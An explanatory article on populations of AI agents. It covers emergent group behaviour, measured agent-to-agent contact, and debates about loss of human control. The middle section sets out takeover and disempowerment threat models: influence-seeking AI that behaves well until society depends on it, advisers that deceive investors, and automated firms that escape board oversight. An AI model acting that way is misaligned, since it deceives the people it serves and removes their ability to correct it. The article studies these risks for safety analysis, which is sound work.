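# Ecosystems of AI agents: how they behave as groups, how they change people, and whether they can still be analysed once established

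## What an agent population is and how its members affect one another

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over several steps by planning, acting through tools such as a browser or a payment account, and reacting to the results. Most current agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Companies and private users have used them to write code, answer customers, book travel and shop. Agents that work in the same places affect one another, even when nobody planned for them to interact. Researchers study how such groups behave as wholes, how people change in response, and how much control anyone keeps over the result. The subject is older than language models, and one of its clearest cases involves two very simple programs.

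### Two pricing programs in 2011

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes two Amazon sellers who each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for more than a million dollars. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen, a biologist, reloaded the page for days and found that once a day one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

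One round of these two steps multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A book that starts at $100 therefore costs about $1,080 after 10 rounds, $11,600 after 20, $1.35 million after 40 and $23.4 million after 52. At one round a day, 52 rounds take seven and a half weeks. Eisen's readings fit the formula closely. The $3,536,675.57 he noted on his second day and the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April are almost exactly eight rounds apart.

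Neither rule looks wrong by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a hair. Eisen's guess about bordeebook was that it had no copy at all, and would have bought profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Put either program opposite a seller with a fixed price of $100 and it settles at once, at $99.83 or $127.06, and stays there. The climb needs both programs, and it happens whenever the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1. (Below 1, the same mechanism would have driven the price towards zero.)

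Both programs were arguably faulty, since neither had an upper limit, which would have stopped the climb, and Eisen noted the lack of any sanity check. But a seller who tested either program against an ordinary competitor would have seen no sign that it needed a limit. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

### The terms

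The two sellers were *principals*, meaning people or organisations on whose behalf an agent acts. An *agent population* consists of two or more agents, often with different owners, that affect one another directly or through something they share. An *agent ecosystem* is that population together with the people, rules and infrastructure it interacts with, which here included Amazon's listing page, its rules for sellers, the buyers and the people with used copies. *Emergent behaviour*, such as the daily rise of 27%, is a pattern in the whole that comes from interaction and that nobody could find or infer by examining any one agent alone.

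Whether the two programs are agents depends on the definition. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), requires an agent to use feedback to adapt how it acts. The booksellers' programs don't meet this requirement because their multipliers never changed. *Machine behaviour*, by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), uses the word for any algorithm that makes decisions, simple or complex. The stricter definition fits the systems that now cause concern, but the booksellers' programs still belong in the subject because their spiral needed no planning or learning, and more capable agents can produce the same spiral.

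Emergent behaviour can also be predictable. Anyone who knew both multipliers could have predicted the climb by multiplying them together, though knowing only one would not have been enough. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that connected agents show behaviours that no individual agent's design fully predicts. This claim is about agents considered one at a time, and it leaves open how far someone who knows all the agents and how they connect can calculate what the group will do.

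### Four routes of influence

Agents can send each other messages, in free text or in a fixed format. Reid and colleagues give the example of an office chatbot that passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent. The request is accurate but omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with what is usually true of the company's travellers and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city, even though both agents act defensibly given the information they have.

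Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. When several of them read and alter the same document, calendar or body of code, each starts from what the others have left there. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 agent tools over 16 months and found that the share going to tools that change their environment, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65%. This figure measures what people have equipped agents to do more than what agents have done, because a downloaded tool may never be used.

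Agents can affect one another through prices and rankings even if they have no other contact and no information about which other agents are present. The booksellers' programs, for example, each read one public number. Trading algorithms in financial markets respond to the same prices and news, and automated accounts on social media can shift what a platform's ranking system shows to everyone, including other automated accounts.

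Agents affect one another most slowly through training data. Developers can train later models on text and code that agents publish today, so the affected agents may not exist yet when the output appears. Rahwan and colleagues describe a general loop in which data shape machines, and the machines then influence what data people produce. People take part in this loop by choosing what to click, keep and post. The repeated changes that people and AI cause in each other are called human–AI coevolution.

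### Levels and situations

Rahwan and colleagues, 23 scientists from fields including biology, economics and computer science, proposed studying machines somewhat as researchers study animals, by observing what the machines do under varied conditions. They distinguished three levels of study.

At the level of the single machine, researchers compare one program across conditions or several programs under the same condition. For example, they might test whether an algorithm that scores prisoners' chances of reoffending behaves oddly on data unlike its training data. At the level of the machine collective, they study how machines interact with one another, as in swarms of tiny robots, Wikipedia's editing programs, and trading algorithms that respond to one another before any human trader can. The third level is mixed groups of people and machines, which the paper ranks among the hardest to study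 and the most important. Its questions there include whether matching algorithms change who ends up with whom, and whether news filters change the distribution of public opinion.

Each bookseller's program would have passed an inspection on its own. The spiral appears only at the collective level, when the two programs are examined together, and it ended at the mixed level, when a person presumably stepped in.

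Reading the code often can't replace this kind of observation, for reasons Rahwan and colleagues give. Companies keep much of the code secret. Even open code may be of little use for predicting behaviour, because behaviour depends on what the program encounters, which the program may itself be changing. Rahwan and colleagues were writing before language-model agents, and they acknowledged that most work on collectives had dealt with simple members, leaving open what happens when the members are sophisticated.

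*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) sorts groups of humans and machines by five types of situation. Machines both helped and harmed across the five.

*Competition* is a contest for something that the actors cannot share. In online auctions, for example, "sniping" programs bid in the last moments. Studies reviewed by Tsvetkova and colleagues found that buyers gain almost nothing from the programs, while first-time bidders who lose to one are less likely to come back, which harms the marketplace.

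*Coordination* means that each actor does best by matching, or by deliberately not matching, what others choose. Simple bots that acted with a little randomness helped groups of people agree sooner when placed at central points of a network. In a different game, groups that mixed people with bots that had learned to imitate people performed worse than both all-human and all-bot groups. An average of the all-human and all-bot results would fall between them, so this finding is some of the better evidence that a mixed group has properties of its own.

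*Cooperation* means doing something that benefits the group at a loss to oneself. People cooperate less when they know they are dealing with bots. A few undisclosed bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation if they are well spread out, although some experiments found no such gain.

*Contagion* is the spread of information, moods and behaviour through social influence. In one study of Twitter, 76% of interactions were between people and only 2% were between bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues still credit bots with considerable influence there, because influencing well-connected users even slightly can set off long chains of reposting.

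*Collective decisions* combine many judgements into one. On Zooniverse, a site where volunteers classify scientific images, volunteers and a machine classifier were better at finding candidate supernovae together than either was alone. But combining them also drove volunteers away, which could make the classifier perform worse.

The review is a selection of examples, not a systematic search, and most of the machines in it are short scripts. It is good evidence that adding machines can move a group's results in either direction, but it does not measure how large these effects are among today's language-model agents.

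### How much contact there is

By late 2026, agents met often in software development but seldom elsewhere, as far as anyone has counted. What the counts mean depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents owned by one organisation, agents from several organisations that have accepted common rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. The available controls, and who can use them, differ among the three.

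In interviews with insurers, banks, marketplaces and agent start-ups in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Individual companies had many agents but had seldom connected them. Customer-service systems often pass a query from one agent to another, but only one agent is active at a time. The exceptions were coding tools that start helper agents to work in parallel, and different employees' assistants that encounter each other in shared documents. These findings are impressions from selected interviews rather than a count.

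The best count comes from GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored. Programmers and agents propose changes there as "pull requests", which others can review before they are accepted. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2,830,284 pull requests by agents in data from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. An AI reviewed 248,641 of them (8.8%), and for 45,269 (1.6%) at least one AI reviewer was a different product from the agent that wrote the pull request. Pull requests reviewed by a different product rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. The totals are lower bounds, since the method misses agents that leave no recognisable signature. The data contain no human reviews, so the totals do not show that people had stopped reviewing.

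The practice appears to be much more common in popular repositories. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests, of which 12,975 had a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 7,625, and agents and people together reviewed another 4,034. Agents therefore reviewed about 35% of all the pull requests, roughly four times the share in the larger dataset. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the two studies detect agents, and the counts may miss maintainers who read code without leaving a comment.

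Agents that interact on GitHub may or may not have the same owner. One maintainer may have switched on both the agent that writes code and the agent that reviews it, or a stranger's agent may have submitted code to a project that has its own review agent.

Card networks and shopping platforms either admit outside agents on stated terms or keep them out. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reported, for example, that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent. Figures on agent commerce come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in it, and the volumes are still small. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reported that Mastercard's chief executive spoke of "early days" and said volumes were not yet significant. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that spending through the agent wallet of the payments company Stripe rose almost 80-fold between early September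 and mid-November, though Stripe does not publish the sums. It also reported that agents placed about 500 of Uber's roughly 320 million rides and orders in the last week of October. Even these small figures overstate contact between agents, because an agent can use an ordinary checkout page without meeting another agent.

**The open internet.** A protocol called x402 lets an agent pay for a web resource in digital currency as part of the request. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* cites a data firm's count of 68.3 million agent payments recorded on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million, or about five cents each. It is hard to tell how many of these payments served anyone's need. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) explains that regular timing and tiny sums are signs of faked trade in other markets, but genuine agents also pay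 automatically, at intervals and in tiny sums. The paper instead tests whether the money reaches a party the payer doesn't control.

Registration is also poor evidence that an agent is at work, let alone dealing with other agents. ERC-8004 is a blockchain standard for public registers that list agents, collect feedback from their clients and record independent checks of their work (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026). On 3 August 2026, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 20,922 registered identities that advertised a service for other software to call. It could link only 605 payment wallets to them, of which 445 had been active. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites two further studies that found many placeholders among the registrations and little real use.

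### The dispute

One price change stopped the booksellers' spiral. It involved only two programs with fixed rules, both prices were public, and nobody's business depended on a book priced at 23 million dollars. The debate about agent populations concerns what happens as these conditions disappear, when thousands of agents adapt to one another under private instructions and do work that the organisations around them no longer know how to do without them. Some researchers think that interaction is a danger in itself and could end human control. Others expect that people can design agent populations much as they design markets and institutions, while sceptics reply that much of the reported group behaviour has been misread. They disagree about whether people could still understand and change such a population after society had come to rely on it.

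## The view that interaction is itself a danger and can end human control

Some researchers think people could lose control of their economies and governments to AI even if no AI system ever rebelled. The loss would come from how agents interact with one another and with human institutions, and it could happen gradually, while most people were getting richer.

The case has four steps. First, a group of individually safe agents can be unsafe. Second, competition favours companies and countries that hand more decisions to agents. Third, agents get better at hitting measurable targets while people understand less and less of the result. Fourth, institutions that no longer need people stop serving them. The steps come from different authors, who do not all accept one another's arguments. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who argued for the third, has disputed the second at length.

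### Safe agents in unsafe groups

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers the first step most fully. It sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. In the report's example, experimenters trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian rule that they pull to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without the special training. Because the experimenters created the conflict deliberately, the result shows that such failures are possible but is weak evidence of how common they would be.

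*Conflict* happens when agents with partly different goals reach one outcome although another possible outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. This definition covers wars and lawsuits as well as overfished lakes. Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a set of simulations in which groups of language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or an allowance for pollution. They tested 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

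*Collusion* is cooperation between agents when other people need them to compete. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Investigators found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

- Information asymmetries: agents know different things, so they may misjudge or deceive one another.
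- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in who deals with whom, can change how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training and customers' choices can reward agents for undesirable traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to one another can enter feedback loops, as the two booksellers' programs did.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss out on good deals, while agents that can bind themselves can also make threats.
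- Emergent agency: harmless parts can combine into a group with abilities or goals that none of them has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers gain new targets, and can use many agents at once.

Some of these factors also make failures harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes several agents with the same weakness checking a piece of work. They may all confidently approve the same mistake, making the result look well checked to a supervisor.

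This step assumes very little. It needs only principals whose interests differ, or agents that lack a shared convention or the same information. It is also the step with the most direct evidence, although much of that comes from simulations with models that are now old. (Newer group experiments have their own section.)

One objection is that more capable agents will coordinate better. Hammond and colleagues largely agree about miscoordination, since agents with the same goal can usually solve their problem by talking. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent can be better at pursuing the interests that cause them.

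A more ambitious version of the objection holds that agents that truly served their principals could negotiate the agreements that people have failed to reach. Hammond and colleagues answer that adults can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. This comparison supports the modest conclusion that greater ability doesn't remove conflict. But adults settle most of their disputes without violence, with the help of courts and contracts.

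### Competition to hand over decisions

People might not keep groups of AI agents under close control, even if those groups are risky. AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) explains why through a story about a "production web".

The story begins with software that studies a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly. Companies that let it do so close deals faster, and the rest fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade with one another, and eventually they need nothing from companies outside the group. Within a few years, most of these companies replace all their human workers with software and robots, and the workers receive generous retirement packages.

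Goods become very cheap, which makes the companies harder to challenge under antitrust law because consumers don't appear to be worse off. The companies also abandon banks as too slow, so regulators lose the records they would have audited. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people agree something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

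Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software takes over engineering before management. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then follow or lose influence. Governments find they could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

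All versions end the same way. Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking, and it hardly matters who leads. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. Correcting or closing one company may achieve little, because another can take over its part. Critch would also try to reduce the pressure, for example by giving companies more cooperative ways to deal with each other.

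The argument assumes that companies with less human involvement win at every stage, that competitors fail to agree on a limit, and that the winners' output gradually stops benefiting people.

Christiano accepts that competition would make companies automate and invest heavily, but asks why the proceeds would stop reaching shareholders. A company whose software served its owners could automate just as fast, join the same web of trades and still pay them when they asked. If the web began to threaten the food supply its owners depend on, the software running the company would warn the board and look for a way out.

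Critch replies that the board would already have given up the meetings at which it could hear such warnings. At first the board meets regularly with the automated chief executive to check that the software's decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software may warn that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does.

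Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. He points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). Applied to delegation, this assumes that small losses compound and that nobody corrects them along the way, which Christiano doubts.

Whether companies that look after people can survive competition depends largely on how much of their output this takes. If it takes only a tiny fraction, as Christiano thinks, they can survive. Critch agrees that the fraction is tiny in the long run, but he worries that early on, companies that ignore human values might quickly outcompete the others.

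The production web is still a thought experiment. Companies do face pressure to automate, but the story includes no data showing that companies with the fewest people in charge do best. Reid and colleagues' interviews also suggest that nothing like the production web existed in mid-2026.

### Better targets and less understanding

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a pessimistic scenario that starts from how machine learning works. In one example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is a different kind of task, because the campaign cannot quickly measure whether it has succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than crime itself, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources.

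Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency. Police forces would reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Legislatures would pass laws that seem to solve problems. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded.

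At first, people could correct many of these failures by noticing them, choosing better measures and banning the worst practices. Christiano thinks this would get harder as the system grew more complex. Choosing better measures would become too difficult for unaided people, so they would use trial and error for that too, again optimising for something easy to measure. Millions of automated systems, each pursuing its own simple target, would then resist large reforms.

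Politics would make matters worse. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might also never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer, and the early symptoms would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion automated employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back.

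The second half of the essay describes a faster and more violent failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because such systems would perform well in tests in order to gain it. They would behave usefully until society depended on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off such a failure. Christiano finds it very plausible, though not certain, that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

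He presents both halves as what happens if researchers fail at "intent alignment", which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. The first two steps do not depend on this failure, so the four steps do not form a single proof. The gradual half also depends on the assumption that AI will do less to help people understand the world than to help others manipulate them. AI tools that explained complex systems well would weaken that assumption.

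Competition might also work in people's favour here. An opaque system that fails costs its owner money, and customers may move to a rival whose systems they can check. But owners and customers can punish only the failures they notice. Christiano argues that if owners give more influence to systems that seem well behaved, they reward the appearance of good behaviour. He also worries that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into larger reforms. Market discipline probably works well when software loses orders or crashes, because the customer finds out at once. It is much weaker when the damage is slow or falls on somebody else, as with a gradual change in what voters believe.

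Organisations are known to chase a number at the expense of its purpose, and Christiano does not claim his concerns are new. His prediction that people would lose the ability to correct the numbers goes beyond anything observed so far. That prediction resembles the models of lock-in that a later section examines.

### Institutions that stop needing people

The fourth step concerns why governments and companies serve people at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. People deliberately influence large institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought. A government, for example, needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

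If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Problems in one part of society also spread to others, since a company can use its wealth to change the law, then use the new law to become wealthier. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could leave people unable to control resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

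The closest historical parallel they offer is the rentier state, whose government gets its income from oil or minerals. It has little need to tax its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. A government that got its income from AI might be in the same position. The parallel has limits, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. But Norway still needs its people to work, run the state and defend it.

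Kulveit and colleagues would regard taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income as a remedy that shifts the burden to the state. People who had lost their economic influence would rely more on the state at a time when it needed them less.

The main objection to this step is that people would keep legal control. They would still own the machines and the companies, and they could still vote governments out. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough. Christiano's misled investors illustrate one way that owners could lose control while keeping all their shares.

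According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), people might also lose influence over the law as the legal order and AI agents gradually adapt to each other, even if agents never become full legal actors. People would take less part in making and applying the law, which could become increasingly alien to them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a bargaining model to study an AI's dependence on people. In the model, the AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as that dependence ends. Its self-interest protects people only while the resources it would lose without their cooperation, plus those it would lose in a conflict, exceed the share that people need. As an invented example, suppose the AI would lose 3% of its resources without human cooperation and another 2% in a conflict, and that people need 4%. People are safe because the AI would lose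 5% in total, which is more than they need. If the first figure falls to 1%, the total falls to 3% and people are no longer safe.

Under the model, the hope that economic growth will make people cheap to keep may fail, because people need land, food and energy, and an AI that wants the same things can outbid them. If the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything that people have, they would lose nothing when bargaining failed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* also concedes that laws that still bound the AI after people lost their leverage would protect them. The objection about legal control therefore still stands, but it needs an explanation of what would keep such laws in force.

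This outcome may not require competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to overrule an AI as a disadvantage to that AI, whatever its goal. It could then be rational for a single system that had to look after human welfare to provide for people while their ability to overrule it withered. The paper compares the result to Tocqueville's mild government, which provides for all its citizens' needs and keeps them in permanent childhood. If the argument is right, reducing competition, as Critch recommends, would not be enough by itself.

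*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) challenges the idea that people need direct control over AI. They might keep control of the things they care about without it, much as a patient decides whether to have an operation but does not direct the surgeon's hands. This is a reasonable correction to scenarios that treat all delegation as a loss of control. But people would still need some way to refuse or change course, and Kulveit and colleagues claim that votes and purchases, two such ways, would lose much of their influence.

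Nobody has observed a whole society going through this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real use of language models, but only among individuals. It examines whether people see reality accurately, recognise what matters to them and act on it. Someone can do all of this and still live in a society that ignores what they want. The paper also predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous agents, so the early stages might look like ordinary inequality between workers.

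People may also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the society in their account slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and come into conflict, which could change the course of events or reverse it. The criticism applies less well to Critch, whose scenario includes governments considering a shutdown, or to Christiano, who expects popular campaigns for reform but thinks they will be badly aimed.

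Workers and soldiers can resist effectively while institutions still need them, but that need disappears in the fourth step. Early resistance could change the outcome, though Jedlička does not promise that it would be peaceful. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI alone could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

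## The view that agent populations can be designed like markets and institutions

People can trade with strangers without knowing whether they are honest, because contracts, courts and credit records deter cheating. Some economists and AI researchers expect a similar approach to work for AI agents. They accept that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, and they propose to design the places where agents meet by setting who may enter, what an action costs and who can stop it. If this works, agents could also do things that human institutions do badly, such as settling disputes too small to be worth negotiating.

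### Choosing the boundary

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. An agent economy may be planned, or it may grow spontaneously as companies adopt agents. Its permeability is how easily events inside it affect the human economy, and the reverse. A test market where agents trade in play money would be planned and almost impermeable. In a spontaneous, fully permeable economy, agents take part in ordinary commerce, as the two booksellers' programs did. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for the spontaneous, permeable kind.

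Tomašev and colleagues want people to choose the boundary between the agent economy and the human economy deliberately, because agents act too fast for anyone to step in. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that they attribute to automated trading. In a permeable agent economy, a similar crash could spread to people's jobs and savings before anyone understood it, so the limits have to exist beforehand. A completely sealed economy would be useless, however, since an agent that books hotel rooms has to deal with real hotels. They therefore suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, with rules and human checks on exchanging it for ordinary money.

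No company or government can set permeability alone, because it results from many separate decisions. Critch's point about competition applies here too, since a company that kept its agents behind a barrier would lose business and do little to protect the wider economy. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised trials, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy or share out water in one farming district.

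### General ability from many specialists

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the revenue and income figures, and a fourth, which can run code, to analyse the trends. The coordinator then writes the report.

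The economic argument is that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so customers will buy cheaper specialists, and software that sends each task to the right specialist will become valuable. Better routing software could then suddenly make the whole network more capable without any change to the individual agents. Developers who tested only single models might not notice.

There is some evidence that teams of agents do better than single agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that a research tool made up of several copies of Anthropic's Claude working in parallel beat a single copy by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. The team also processed 3.75 times as much text, so some of the gain came from extra computing. All the copies had the same developer and served the same user, and Epoch AI is much less certain about agents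 from competing companies.

The patchwork argument also relied on the weaknesses of single agents. In late 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not manage software tasks that take a person more than three hours. By May 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one model could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours about half the time. The argument from cost still holds, since a specialist can still be cheaper than a model that does everything.

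If general ability can come from a network of agents, safety work has to cover the market as well as the individual models. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and law. One market rule would charge agents for cluttering a shared database. An agent would pay a high fee for adding text that was 95% redundant with existing entries, and a low fee for adding new, checkable information. This is a Pigouvian tax, which makes the agent's owner pay for the harm that clutter does to everyone who searches the database.

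Tomašev and colleagues' boldest suggestion is that many agents may be easier to govern than one AGI, because regulators can watch dealings between agents more easily than they can read a model's internal workings. This is plausible if the dealings are visible and mean what they appear to mean. But Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "leakage problem". The market is valuable only because it affects the outside world, and every channel through which it does so could also carry harm. People who approve the agents' actions might face more requests than they could check, or a capable system might manipulate them.

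### Bargaining for five cents

Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The usual version of the Coase theorem holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, rational people will deal with such harms efficiently without the state (Lü, 2025, *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*). Bargaining normally costs something, so the theorem has had limited practical use. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could change this. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, also expects AI to make bargaining costs collapse, with agents acting as people's "faithful representatives".

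Suppose a workshop's noise costs each of 1,000 residents $3, while the noisy work earns its owner $2,000. Stopping it would save the residents $3,000 and cost the owner $2,000, for a net gain of $1,000. If the owner has a legal right to make the noise, the residents must offer at least $2,000, or $2 each. If bargaining costs another $5 per resident, each would have to spend $7 to avoid a $3 loss, so the noise continues. If it costs 5 cents, each spends $2.05 and is 95 cents better off. The deal is worth making whenever bargaining costs less than $1 per resident.

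If the residents have a right to quiet, the owner would have to pay $3,000 for permission to earn $2,000, so the owner stops. When bargaining is cheap, the noise ends no matter who holds the right, although the right still determines who pays. Cheap bargaining can also let a nuisance continue when it is worth more than the harm it causes. If the noise earned $4,000 and the residents had the right to quiet, the owner could compensate all of them and keep $950 if bargaining cost 5 cents a head, but would have to stop the noise if it cost $5 a head.

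Regulation could stop the noise too, but an official would need to find out how much the residents valued quiet and how much the owner valued making noise. The hope is that, if bargaining were cheap, they would supply this information themselves. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting cheaper, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to understand. They treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

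The example also assumes that all 1,000 residents pay. A resident who refuses still gets the quiet if the others pay, and saves $2.05. Since nobody will pay the owner more than $2.95, the deal needs at least 678 residents. Requiring every resident to sign would prevent this free riding, but then any resident could hold out for a larger share of the gain. Faster negotiation would not remove the incentive to free ride or to hold out.

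*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies this objection to automation. In its model, a company that replaces workers also reduces the spending that other companies rely on. Each company does best by automating, regardless of what the others do, so an agreement among all of them to limit automation would not hold even if negotiating it cost nothing. Giving every worker a bargaining agent would not help either, because workers bargain with their own employer and the harm falls on other companies. More generally, cheap agents directly address only the first of the four assumptions that *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) lists behind the theorem: bargaining costs nothing, people know one another's preferences, they act rationally, and they behave the same whether or not they start with the right being bargained over.

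Supporters of designed markets can answer that participation need not be voluntary. The database fee applies to every agent that writes to the database, and a market operator can make payment a condition of entry. A residents' association could bind everybody by majority vote, although people who didn't mind the noise would then have to pay as well. This answers the free-riding objection, but it requires something much like a small government with the power to tax. Agents would still make it easier to find out what the members want.

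### Roles, records and courts

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that markets need many legal rules to work well. Sales depend on property and contract law, and corporate law creates companies. Even a person's legal identity is an institution. China's Qin dynasty, for example, imposed surnames on people so that it could tax and conscript them.

Agents mostly lack such institutions, so someone who loses money to an agent may not know whom to sue. One remedy is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. But Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can't foresee much of what it will do. Another remedy is to treat the agent like a company, with its own assets that a court can seize. Records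 of past behaviour let future partners avoid an agent that breaks contracts, but a permanent record might exclude an agent because of one accident. Hadfield and Koh leave most of these choices open, but they claim that the outcome depends on institutions that people can still design.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) goes further and proposes giving agents defined roles, like those in human institutions. Developers commonly align a model by having people rate its answers and then training it towards the answers they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Societies rely instead on roles. A court can function because judges, lawyers and juries have defined duties, whoever holds the positions. Some agents would have the role of checking others. A labour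 department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, while a court's AI might test whether the government's own risk assessments were constitutional. People would fill some of the roles.

The evidence Evans and colleagues offer is more about reasoning than government. Their earlier study found that some reasoning models do better on hard problems by simulating a debate between several points of view. This doesn't show that AI auditors would restrain powerful companies. The auditors may also share a weakness with the systems they check, as Gradient Institute warned.

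Supporters disagree about how well aligned the agents must be. *Distributional AGI Safety* requires every agent in the market to be aligned. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on that framework but doubt that training can guarantee alignment. They would use monitoring, rewards and penalties to make obeying the rules the best option even for a misaligned agent. This requires less trust in each agent, but penalties deter only agents that expect to be caught and have something to lose.

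### Unequal and unfaithful agents

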